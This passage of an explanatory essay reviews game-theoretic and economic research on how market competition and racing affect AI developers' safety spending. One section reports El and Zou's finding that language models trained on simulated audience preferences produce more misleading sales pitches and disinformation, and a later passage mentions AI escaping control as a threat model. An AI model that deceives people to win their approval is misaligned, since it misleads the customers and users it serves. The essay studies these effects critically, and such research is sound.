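When accidents cost a seller money, it has a reason to be safer than its rivals. Tsoy models firms that build on one provider's language model. The provider first chooses how much safety training to give the language model. Each firm then negotiates a fee to use it, adds its own safety training, and decides how much to sell, with prices determined as in Cournot competition. More safety training reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns.

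Tsoy's formulas show roughly how much rivalry adds to the firms' safety spending. If four travel agencies offer services that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a cut in one agency's accident costs is worth twice as much to that agency as to the industry, because half of its gain comes from its rivals' losses. If doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents, each agency will aim for about 40% more training than would be best for their joint profit.

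Ten competing agencies each aim for twice as much safety as they would if they formed a cartel to maximize joint profit, but a third less than each would if only two agencies competed. Each of the ten sells less than each of the two would, so it saves less by preventing accidents.

The provider's fees don't capture the full value of its safety training. If it has half the bargaining power, it gets back at most half of what the training is worth to the firms. Tsoy finds that the provider does more safety training when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token, because token fees raise the firms' costs and leave less for the provider to collect. It also does more when it has more customers, since the same training serves them all. With enough customers, it does so much that the firms add nothing of their own.

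So the model gives some support to having a single large provider, but also to competition among the firms that buy from it. Tsoy briefly considers several providers and expects lower fees but the same amount of safety training, provided that switching is costly for firms. If switching is free, the providers undercut each other until they earn nothing and leave the market. Firms that use an open-weight model instead generally end up with less total safety, because no provider is adding to it. Commoditization therefore does more harm among providers than among firms.

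In the model, firms spend nothing on safety if accidents cost them nothing, however many firms there are. The model doesn't cover catastrophic risks, and its measure of market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. It therefore gives a reason to expect firms to compete on everyday reliability, but not on protecting people who aren't their customers.

### Scrutiny of the leaders

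Well-known companies have more reputation to lose, which can give careless newcomers an advantage. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each train a model on their own data. Each company decides how to split its data between teaching performance and teaching safety. The two goals partly conflict, so making a model safer makes it less useful. The public holds the established company to a stricter safety standard, and the newcomer can enter the market once its model performs at least as well as the established company's.

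If the newcomer faces no safety standard, it can enter with a limited amount of data even against a company with an unlimited amount. Against a company with limited data, the amount of data the newcomer needs grows more slowly as that company gets bigger. In an example with settings based on language models, a tenfold increase in the established company's data at first multiplies the amount the newcomer needs by ten, later by only about 5.6, and eventually doesn't raise it at all.

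The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards get closer. Against a company with unlimited data, the newcomer needs almost eight times as much data when the difference between the standards halves, and further halvings raise that amount even faster.

This is a very simple model of AI training, and Jagadeesan and colleagues don't test it on real markets. But it shows how public demand for safety could partly backfire. If only the leaders have to meet that demand, their AI models become less useful and others can catch up more easily. That would speed up commoditization and move customers towards the companies with the least reputation to protect. The less restricted models could also be better, so Kannegieter's worry that customers will switch to equally good models with fewer restrictions may be too mild.

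### Which customers ask for safety

How much safety an AI company can sell also depends on its customers. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, compares the use of AI by businesses, governments, consumers and AI companies themselves. It draws on desk research and dozens of interviews with companies, investors, officials and AI safety experts.

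Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses to demand more safety than consumers do. Large companies are cautious, have rules to follow and employ security staff who watch what new software does. An electricity company, for example, could face lawsuits if an AI system disrupted its supply. Governments are likely to be even more cautious, especially about military uses, and are more likely than other customers to care about catastrophes. But a government can also press an AI company to remove safeguards, and Gertz and Kilcrease cite Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon as an example.

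Consumers may worry about thieves stealing their data, but they have less reason to care whether the same product makes cyberattacks on other people easier. Gertz and Kilcrease add that people have rarely given much attention to how online products use their data. Companies also make money from consumer products by keeping people engaged, which gives them a goal other than safety.

AI that a company uses only internally has no outside customers to demand safety. Its developer may think it needs fewer safeguards because the public will never use it, and outsiders will find the system hard to check. This lack of outside pressure and scrutiny matters more as AI companies use their own models to build the next ones.

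People in the industry generally expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue. Gertz and Kilcrease take this as a good sign because it could start a "race to the top" in which developers compete to show that their models are reliable. They expect this competition to help protect the public too, though imperfectly. Businesses still have little reason to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders.

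Businesses also have trouble telling which models are safe. Developers publish model cards, documents that describe a new model and its tests, but the cards differ from company to company and seem to be written for other AI developers. Independent evaluators such as METR write mainly for researchers. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a business may unknowingly buy riskier AI than it wanted, or give up and buy none. In the reputation model, this confusion makes customers less likely to notice a fault, which raises the premium needed to keep developers honest.

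Some large insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't estimate the risks. Gertz and Kilcrease worry that this will discourage businesses from using AI. The exclusions could also make businesses that still use AI more careful about which model they choose, since they would have to pay for any accident themselves.

Anthropic's success is weak evidence that buyers pay for safety. The company has built its public image on safety, and Gertz and Kilcrease report that businesses provide a substantial majority of its revenue. But in the Menlo Ventures survey it was especially strong in coding, where customers can easily see whether the product works, and many of them may simply want the best coding model. Better evidence would come from customers who had to choose between a safer model and one that was cheaper or more capable.

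### Training models to please customers

Customers sometimes reward a seller for misleading them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when they learn from what customers like. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles.

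For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. They tested the models on 1,024 new cases for each task and used the larger GPT-4o to look for deception and other harmful content. Human evaluators checked whether its judgments were accurate.

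The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. The win rates are against the untrained version of the same model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Qwen win rate | Llama win rate | Harmful content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | 53.0% | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
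| Elections | 53.0% | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 52.4% | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | 57.5% | 52.4% | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. At least part of the result also seems to hold for real people. People who compared pairs of product descriptions preferred the one from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases (56%).

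The paper's best-known figures make the effect seem larger than it was. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained by different methods. The "sales" figure measures how far the model's share of contests won exceeded an even split. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about one more misleading pitch in every 300. The abstract's election figures pair the votes won by Llama with the disinformation produced by Qwen.

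Winning more customers or readers was also only loosely linked to deception. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more customers, and Llama's social media posts won more readers while containing less disinformation. The clearest evidence for a link is Qwen's social media posts, which gained the most readers and contained almost three times as much disinformation as before.

The simulated customers also never received the products, so they couldn't discover a false claim and refuse to buy again. In the reputation model, no premium is enough to keep a seller honest if customers never find out. Real customers would notice some false claims, such as a wrong battery life, much sooner than others.

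El and Zou present their results as evidence about market competition, but they didn't vary the number of competitors. They trained models to win an audience's approval, and a monopolist could do the same to sell more or hold people's attention for longer. Wanting customers' money is what tempts a company to mislead them, and that motive can be just as strong without rivals.

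## How racing to be first changes spending on safety

A developer with plenty of money can still neglect safety, because careful work takes time and a rival might finish first. The third premise is about this pressure, which researchers have studied mostly with game theory, the mathematics of choices in which each player's best move depends on what the others do.

The resulting models mostly agree on whether rivals take more risk than a lone developer would, but they disagree on whether each extra rival makes things worse. Because of that disagreement, it matters which assumptions lead to which answer.

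### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

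A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. For companies, enmity would include the profit they lose by coming second.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, so on average it is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

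se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

(If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.)

Adding teams doesn't change what a team gains by cutting safety, but it reduces what the team expects to lose. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of disaster, and a given team wins half the time when there are two teams but only one time in ten when there are ten. At μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A lone team has no rival to beat, so it would choose complete safety.

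The results also depend on what the teams know. The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster when μ = 2, a value at which skill matters more and cutting safety matters less.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
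| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak will try to compensate by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, the head start that Bostrom called slack. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to that lead divided by e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

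More teams can occasionally make the race safer. If each team knows just its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. When capability matters enough, this effect outweighs the extra rivalry. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

Two of the assumptions are extreme: that the slightest lead wins the race, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. A preliminary draft of *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes both for a race between two players. If the player who is behind still has a fair chance, making capabilities public is often safer than keeping them private, because players who learn that they are far apart compete less. But the race becomes more dangerous if the loser's AI can also do harm. Losers tend to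 be the weaker players, who take fewer precautions, and each player can rely on the other's precautions instead of taking its own.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly suggest encouraging teams to merge. They also suggest steering research towards methods where teams gain little by cutting safety, and reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. Lower enmity always reduces the risk in their model, and it doesn't require a monopoly. In the table, halving the enmity between five teams who know nothing about capabilities cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

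### Dividing the same resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the University of Chicago model mentioned earlier. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom", a catastrophe that hits every firm no matter which one caused it.

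One model of the race to AGI divides a fixed total of industry resources among different numbers of firms. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

This assumption describes mergers and break-ups better than it describes new firms entering the market, which usually bring their own money, like the investor with $100 billion in Amodei's example. But the assumption still shows that dividing an industry can make it less safe even if nobody in it becomes poorer overall.

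With enough firms in the race, AGI is worth less than nothing to the firm that builds it. Suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner, and every firm loses 20 if doom occurs. With few firms and a 20% chance of doom, winning is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If more firms raise that chance to 40%, winning is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

Winning is then worth −2, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win faces the same 40% chance of doom without the prize, which is worth −8, so it keeps racing. At the critical number of firms, winning is worth exactly zero. In this example, that happens when the chance of doom reaches one in three.

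Dziuda says in an article about the research (UChicago Harris, 2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about AI while spending billions to build it. Their calls for regulation could be both sincere and self-interested, because rules that bind every firm would let each one slow down without falling behind its rivals.

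If every firm gets more computing power, AGI always arrives sooner. Below the critical number it also becomes safer, but above it the chance of doom rises. This is probably because a firm's best use of extra resources depends on what it expects from winning. If AGI is worth having, more safety work makes the firm more likely to benefit from it. If AGI is worth less than nothing, the firm is racing only because losing would be worse. Its rivals' extra resources bring them closer to winning, so it puts its own into speed.

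This model comes closest to supporting the idea that developers with spare money spend more on safety. Extra money improves safety when there are few rivals but reduces it when there are many. The number of rivals at which the effect reverses depends on things nobody can measure yet, such as the value of winning and the chance of catastrophe, so nobody knows whether a market with three or four frontier developers is above or below it.

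The same uncertainty affects policy. Limiting computing power could reduce safety if there are few firms, because they would have less to spend on safety. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. If one firm makes a believable commitment to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these policies helps only in some conditions.

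### When any developer can cause the catastrophe

One of the three, Mattias Polborn, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) finds that two competitors can be the most dangerous number, and that adding more makes each competitor more careful.

In this model, each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions, measured by x, make the AI more powerful. But beyond some unknown level of x, an AI causes a catastrophe for everyone, so the overall risk depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Polborn compares this to some Manhattan Project physicists' fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

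If there is no catastrophe, developer i wins the prize with probability xᵢᵅ divided by the sum of xᵅ over all developers. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. When α is close to zero, all developers have about the same chance, and when it is very large, the most powerful AI almost always wins. A developer's payoff is π if it wins, 0 if it loses and −1 if there is a catastrophe, so π is the value of winning relative to the loss from catastrophe.

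A developer with tighter restrictions than its loosest rival reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match that rival. The most reckless developer, the one with the highest π, therefore sets the level of restrictions for all developers.

How reckless developers become depends on what each would gain and lose by being slightly more reckless than the others. Suppose all N developers have the same x, so each wins with probability 1/N, and one of them raises its x by 1%.

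Its chance of winning rises by α × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) percentage points, which equals α(N − 1)/N². Since winning is worth π, the gain is απ(N − 1)/N².

Meanwhile, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by some percentage, ε. A catastrophe costs the developer 1, plus the prize it could have expected to win, π/N. So the developer holds back only if:

ε(1 + π/N) ≥ απ(N − 1)/N²

Dividing both sides by (1 + π/N) gives:

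ε ≥ α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π))

The right-hand side is the pull towards recklessness. The stronger it is, the more dangerous the next step has to be before developers stop. Here is the pull for α = 2:

| Number of developers | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| π = 10 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.90 |

If the gain from winning is half the loss from a catastrophe, the incentive to cut safety spending is strongest with two developers. If the gain is ten times the loss, the incentive grows as the number of developers rises from two to four, and with five it is still well above its level with two.

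In Polborn's simplest example, the risk rises in proportion to x, and a pull of P leads to a catastrophe with probability P/(1 + P). At π = 0.5, going from two developers to five lowers that probability from 17% to 13%. At π = 10, the same change raises it from 45% to 52%.

By the same formula, two developers are worse than three exactly when π < 1. The pull is απ/(2(2 + π)) with two and 2απ/(3(3 + π)) with three. The first is larger if 3(3 + π) > 4(2 + π), which simplifies to π < 1.

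A developer with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning the prize and causing the catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost anyone would refuse if the catastrophe were human extinction, whatever the prize, so π should be below 1. That seems right for people whose own survival is at stake. But many catastrophes would kill other people and leave the company's owners alive. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, while winning the race might make it worth many times more. For a company that considers only its shareholders, π could be far above 1, and a third or fourth rival would then make a catastrophe more likely.

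Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers are no more reckless than existing developers. Suppose a third developer with π = 1 joins two with π = 0.5. The pull rises from 0.20 to 0.33 because the newcomer's preferences now determine the level for everyone. A larger field is more likely to include such a developer.

The value of α often matters more than the number of developers. Raising α from 2 to 20 increases the pull between two developers with π = 0.5 from 0.20 to 2, and the chance of catastrophe in the simplest example from 17% to 67%. If the prize has any value, a large enough α leads every developer to drop all restrictions. The same can happen at a lower α if developers expect it of each other, because one developer's restraint is pointless once the others have dropped theirs.

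Polborn concludes that developers may need regulation or some way to coordinate, and that having several of them is not necessarily bad for safety.

### Deciding when to release

Firms can also invest in safety by delaying release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that have already built an AI product and must decide when to release it. A firm can release its product in the first of two periods, or spend that period testing it and decide in the second whether to release it. The product is unsafe with probability λ. Testing may miss a fault, but releasing the product always reveals it, and the firm can then withdraw the product before it does more harm.

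They begin with a monopolist. In each period, a safe product earns it a profit of 1 and gives consumers a surplus, C, the benefit they get beyond what they pay. An unsafe product does harm D, of which the firm pays L in liability. The monopolist releases the product when society would want it to only if:

(D − L)/L = C/1

The left side compares the harm that falls on others with the harm the firm pays for, and the right side compares the benefit to consumers with the firm's profit. The monopolist is too eager to release if the left side is larger and too cautious if it is smaller.

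Suppose that a safe product earns a monopolist 1 and gives consumers 2, an unsafe product does harm of 30, and testing would find any fault. Society would want an immediate release only if the chance of a fault were below 1 in 11, or about 9%. A monopolist liable for 10 would use the same limit. If it were liable for only 5, its limit would be 17%. If it were liable for the full 30, its limit would be about 3%, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit.

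So a monopolist's caution depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for, and a lack of rivals alone does not make it careful. If a disaster were large enough, no company could pay even the 10 in this example, and the monopolist would be too eager.

Suppose two firms each face a 10% chance of a fault and a liability of 10 if one occurs. That chance is just above the monopolist's limit, so a monopolist would test first. Releasing immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. But a firm that releases first also keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters. If the two products have fairly similar risks (a correlation of 0.5), the chance that both are safe is about 86%, so going first gains the firm about 0.86 for each unit of market share it keeps above one half.

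If the first firm to release would keep 70% of the market, the gain is 0.17, which is more than the expected loss of 0.1. Each firm therefore releases at once, whatever it expects the other to do. Neither gets ahead, and both are worse off than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

If the first firm would keep 60%, the gain is about 0.09, too little to justify releasing alone. But if both release, they share the market and each bears only half of the expected loss, or 0.05, so a firm that expects its rival to release will do the same. Both would be better off waiting, and would wait if each trusted the other to, but fear that the other will release can start the race anyway. If the first firm would keep only 55%, the gain is about 0.04 and both firms wait.

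Firms are also more likely to race when their products share the same risks, as AI products built in similar ways may. If one product is safe, the others probably are too, so the firms can expect to compete for the same customers later, which makes an early lead more valuable.

Competition can also make firms wait too long. Suppose the two products are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. The chance of a fault is 12%, tests catch 80% of faults, and the first firm would keep 55% of the market. The table shows a firm's expected earnings over the two periods.

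| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Firm waits | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Waiting is better for the firm whether its rival releases or waits. If the rival releases, the firm learns whether its own product is safe without having to release it. So both wait and earn about 0.45 in total, although they would have earned 0.56 by releasing. A single owner of both products would have released at least one of them immediately.

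This second failure deprives society of useful products, but it isn't a shortage of safety. In the example, the chance of harm is 12% with an immediate release and about 4% if both firms test first. The failure also depends on being able to withdraw a faulty product before it does much damage. If the first accident were irreversible, a firm could learn nothing useful from releasing early and would gain nothing by waiting for a rival to try.

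Choi and colleagues leave out price competition, so their results come only from timing. The outcome depends mainly on the size of the first-mover advantage, which they assume rather than measure. They recommend setting liability according to the monopoly formula, and then reducing the first-mover advantage and the similarity of AI products. Since governments may have few ways to reduce either, Choi and colleagues think direct rules on risky releases, such as those in the EU's AI Act, may be justified.

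### Why the models disagree about numbers

An extra rival can change both what developers gain and what they lose by cutting safety. Cutting safety becomes more tempting if the loss shrinks faster than the gain. The table shows how each changes when the number of developers rises from two to five. For Armstrong and colleagues' model, it uses the case where nobody knows any team's capability.

| Model | Gain from cutting safety | Cost of cutting safety |
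|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Unchanged | Falls by 60% |
| Polborn, π = 0.5 | Falls by 36% | Falls by 12% |
| Polborn, π = 10 | Falls by 36% | Falls by 50% |

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness does harm only if the team wins, and each team is less likely to win a crowded race. In Polborn's model, a careless developer can cause a catastrophe even if it would have lost the race. Part of what the developer loses in a catastrophe is therefore the same however many rivals it has. It also loses its chance of winning the prize, which shrinks as rivals join. When the prize is large, this lost chance makes up most of the loss, and Polborn's model behaves much more like the older Armstrong model.

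Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' model because the first firm to reach AGI gets the reward. It also gives each firm fewer resources as the number of firms grows. Choi and colleagues model only one or two firms, so their results can't settle the disagreement.

Different dangers may fit different models. If the main danger is that the first AI to surpass human abilities escapes control, the winner's precautions matter most, and fewer developers would probably be safer. If the main danger is that criminals will misuse whichever powerful AI has the weakest safeguards, a developer in fifth place can do as much damage as the leader. This second case is closer to Polborn's model, where going from five developers to two can either raise or lower the risk.

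### From one developer to two

The models' results are much more consistent on the effect of the first rival. A lone developer is completely safe in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, and Polborn's formula gives a pull of zero when N = 1. Both results follow partly from the assumption that a developer with no rivals wins the whole prize however weak its AI is, so it gains nothing by taking risks. A real monopolist can usually earn more from a better product, so it might accept some danger to get one.

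*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this. In its model, two firms each keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that ruins both firms depends on the more advanced of their technologies and lasts until both have stopped.

They prove that two rivals never stop before a monopolist would, and often go further. With the settings of one of their examples, a firm whose only rival never got started would stop after about 1.9 units of time. Two active rivals can go on to about 3.5, when the risk per unit of time is nearly twice as high. This monopolist still accepts considerable risk for profit.

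These results support the third premise for the step from one developer to two, if being first is valuable enough. An exception is Choi and colleagues' model, in which firms wait, making products late instead of dangerous. The case for going from ten developers to three is much weaker because it depends on which danger matters most and how much the developers stand to lose. The 2026 market, with three or four frontier developers, is already past the step from one to two, which is dangerous across the models.

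Rivals may be able to stop racing without merging. Fudenberg and Koh cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who both said in January 2026 that they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did too. In the model, whether firms can do this depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped. If they learn slowly, both may race until a disaster happens, because a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival, unaware, keeps racing. If they learn quickly enough, both always stop eventually, and the average time they lose waiting for each other is roughly proportional to the delay in learning that the other has stopped.

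The outcome of a race depends on whether firms trust each other to stop, as well as on speed. If each firm thinks its rival will probably never stop, both race to disaster even when they would rather not. A monopoly would remove this problem, but so could a reliable way for the firms to check on each other.

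## Does commoditization weaken the race?

Most theoretical models of AI races take the prize for coming first as given. Commoditization would shrink that prize, which is the best reason to think it could help safety. If rivals can copy a new AI model within months, its developer earns extra profit only for those months. The developer has less reason to hurry, and its investors have less reason to fund a larger training run.

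In Amodei's simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $3 billion in a year after running costs. If rivals match it after four months and the price then falls to the cost of running it, it earns $1 billion, which just pays for the training. Few investors would fund a run costing twice as much for the same return. *Unit economics vs the singularity* suggests that economics rather than physics may set the upper limit on how good models become.

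Copying can also make coming second less painful, which lowers the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model and makes the teams more careful.

### When a catastrophe would hit everyone

The size of the prize matters even more if the fear of catastrophe doesn't hold developers back. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't, however bad the catastrophe would be. Two players, which could be companies or countries, race to deploy AGI. The leader pays a cost, I, to deploy it, and the AGI is safe with probability p. A safe AGI is worth V, of which the follower gets a share, S, and the leader gets the rest. An unsafe one costs each player D. Their expected payoffs are:

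Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

A player that expects its rival to deploy will compare these two. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, is the same in both, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever:

(1 − 2S)pV > I

Suppose AGI costs 10 to deploy and is 80% likely to be safe. If it is safe, the leader gains 25 and the follower gains nothing. If it causes a catastrophe, each player loses 100. Going first is then worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10, and following is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20, so each player tries to go first even though it expects a loss. If each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −30 and −40, and going first would still be better by 10.

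With the original numbers, going first beats following once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only above 37.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens this region, because it raises the upper limit to 62.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged.

The firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model can fall into the same trap. In both models, the trap depends on each player expecting its rival to go ahead. A player that trusted its rival to wait would compare −10 with zero and wait too, so the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan notes that an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation when the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the different result to assuming that the race is already under way. The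 cancellation is therefore a stronger reason for pessimism about rivals that have already stopped trusting each other than about rivals that haven't.

### Sharing the prize

Tan proposes two main remedies. One is a private liability that only the leader would pay, so that it doesn't cancel out. The other is to give the follower part of the prize.

A catastrophe would hit both players, so in the example deployment is worthwhile for them jointly only if AGI is worth at least 62.5. The leader would wait until AGI reached that value if it faced a liability of twice D, here 200, or if the follower received 40% of the prize. At 50%, neither player would want to go first, because the follower would get just as much without paying the cost.

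Smaller doses of each work well together:

| Follower's share | Leader's liability | Value of AGI at which players rush |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 20% | 0 | 20.8 |
| 0% | 100 | 37.5 |
| 20% | 100 | 62.5 |

Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan suggests that developers pay a deposit in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. This is stricter than the formula, which charges the leader only if its AGI is unsafe. Tan admits that no company or country could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and thinks full liability suits disasters that society would survive. A player that expects total dominance might also accept losing its deposit, so Tan wants to share the prize as well.

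*The Windfall Clause*, by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, sets out the best-known plan for sharing AI profits. AI companies would promise now to donate a large part of any extremely large profits they make later. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Take the earlier case in which a lead of 0.3 allowed the leader a safety level of only 0.3. Suppose the winner must donate half of its prize, and every firm values the donated money at 80% of what it would be worth as its own profit. The chance of disaster then falls from 70% to 46% under Bova and colleagues' formula.

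If the firms placed no value on the donations, the clause would have no net effect. Winning would be less attractive, but each firm would also have less to lose from a disaster, which in this model costs it only its share of the benefits. Who chooses the causes therefore matters, since firms may care little about causes that a rival picked.

Commoditization mostly passes the prize to customers, whose gains the losing developer may not value much. In Tan's example, suppose customers take half of AGI's value and the follower still gets nothing. Both limits of the suicide region double, to 25 and 75. An AGI worth 20 would no longer start a rush, but one worth 50 would. A smaller prize therefore delays the suicide region until AI becomes more valuable. To eliminate the region, commoditization would have to narrow the gap between the leader's and the follower's earnings, which would happen if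 copying were quick enough.

Customers take their share without a treaty, an advantage over Tan's remedies. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, objects that those remedies need an authority with power over every competitor, and no such authority exists. Rivals might still make a deal that both want to keep. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, describe such a deal, in which the player that is behind gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

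### Reasons to keep racing

Even if today's leads don't last, developers may think a future one will. A model that could improve itself might stay ahead of its rivals permanently. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that its next lead will be permanent and worth $1 trillion. That chance is worth $10 billion, ten times what the four-month lead earned in Amodei's example. Copying would remove this motive to race only if it also threatened the lead that developers expect to last.

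Graylin (2026) argues in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that commoditization threatens the final lead, and that the first company to build AGI won't capture most of its value. Graylin, a technology executive who also researches the economics of AI, compares AI developers with Cisco, which made equipment for the early internet. Cisco was right about the internet, and in March 2000 it was the most valuable company in the world. Its shares then lost about 86% of their value and did not recover until December 2025.

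But developers race for the prize they expect, whether or not it exists. When SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed to sell shares, it estimated its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. Graylin points out that the world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on IT and software, and infers that the rest must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. Companies have reasons to give investors large numbers, so spending is better evidence of what managers believe than a filing is. Anthropic made its huge commitments for computing power when open-weight models were only months behind. Some of that capacity will serve customers, but the speed of copying clearly hasn't deterred the company from making large bets.

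Governments may want to be first for reasons other than profit. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, and for them the prize includes military and political power, which cheap tokens don't reduce. But a government may care more about getting AI used than about being first. According to Graylin, China is trying to spread AI through its economy, with targets of 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. If a country mostly wants its companies to use AI, it benefits when AI becomes a commodity, whoever invented it.

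Some developers also race because they think their rivals are careless. Suppose the developer in Tan's example believes that its own AGI would be 80% safe and its rival's only 70%. By going first, it lowers the chance of a catastrophe costing 100 by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would be willing to go first for any profit, however small. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning behind it in public statements by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Commoditization can't weaken this motive, and could strengthen it if it brought in rivals that the developer trusted even less.

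### Whether competition speeds up research

As AI becomes a commodity, a developer without the best model soon has to compete with free ones, which can put it out of business. To avoid this, developers may spend heavily on research even if leading the market becomes less profitable.

Economists have argued about whether competition weakens the incentive to innovate since the 1940s, when Joseph Schumpeter defended monopoly profits as the reward that pays for innovation. If competitors copy an invention at once, the inventor earns nothing extra from it and has little reason to invent. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow identified an opposing effect, which is that a monopolist's profits from an invention partly replace profits it already earns. A monopolist that earns 100 a year and could earn 120 with a new invention gains only 20, while a newcomer that earns nothing and takes over the market with the same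 invention gains 120.

The two arguments are compatible. A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would earn after innovating minus the profit it earns now. Competition reduces both, so it encourages research when it reduces current profit by more than later profit, and discourages research in the opposite case.

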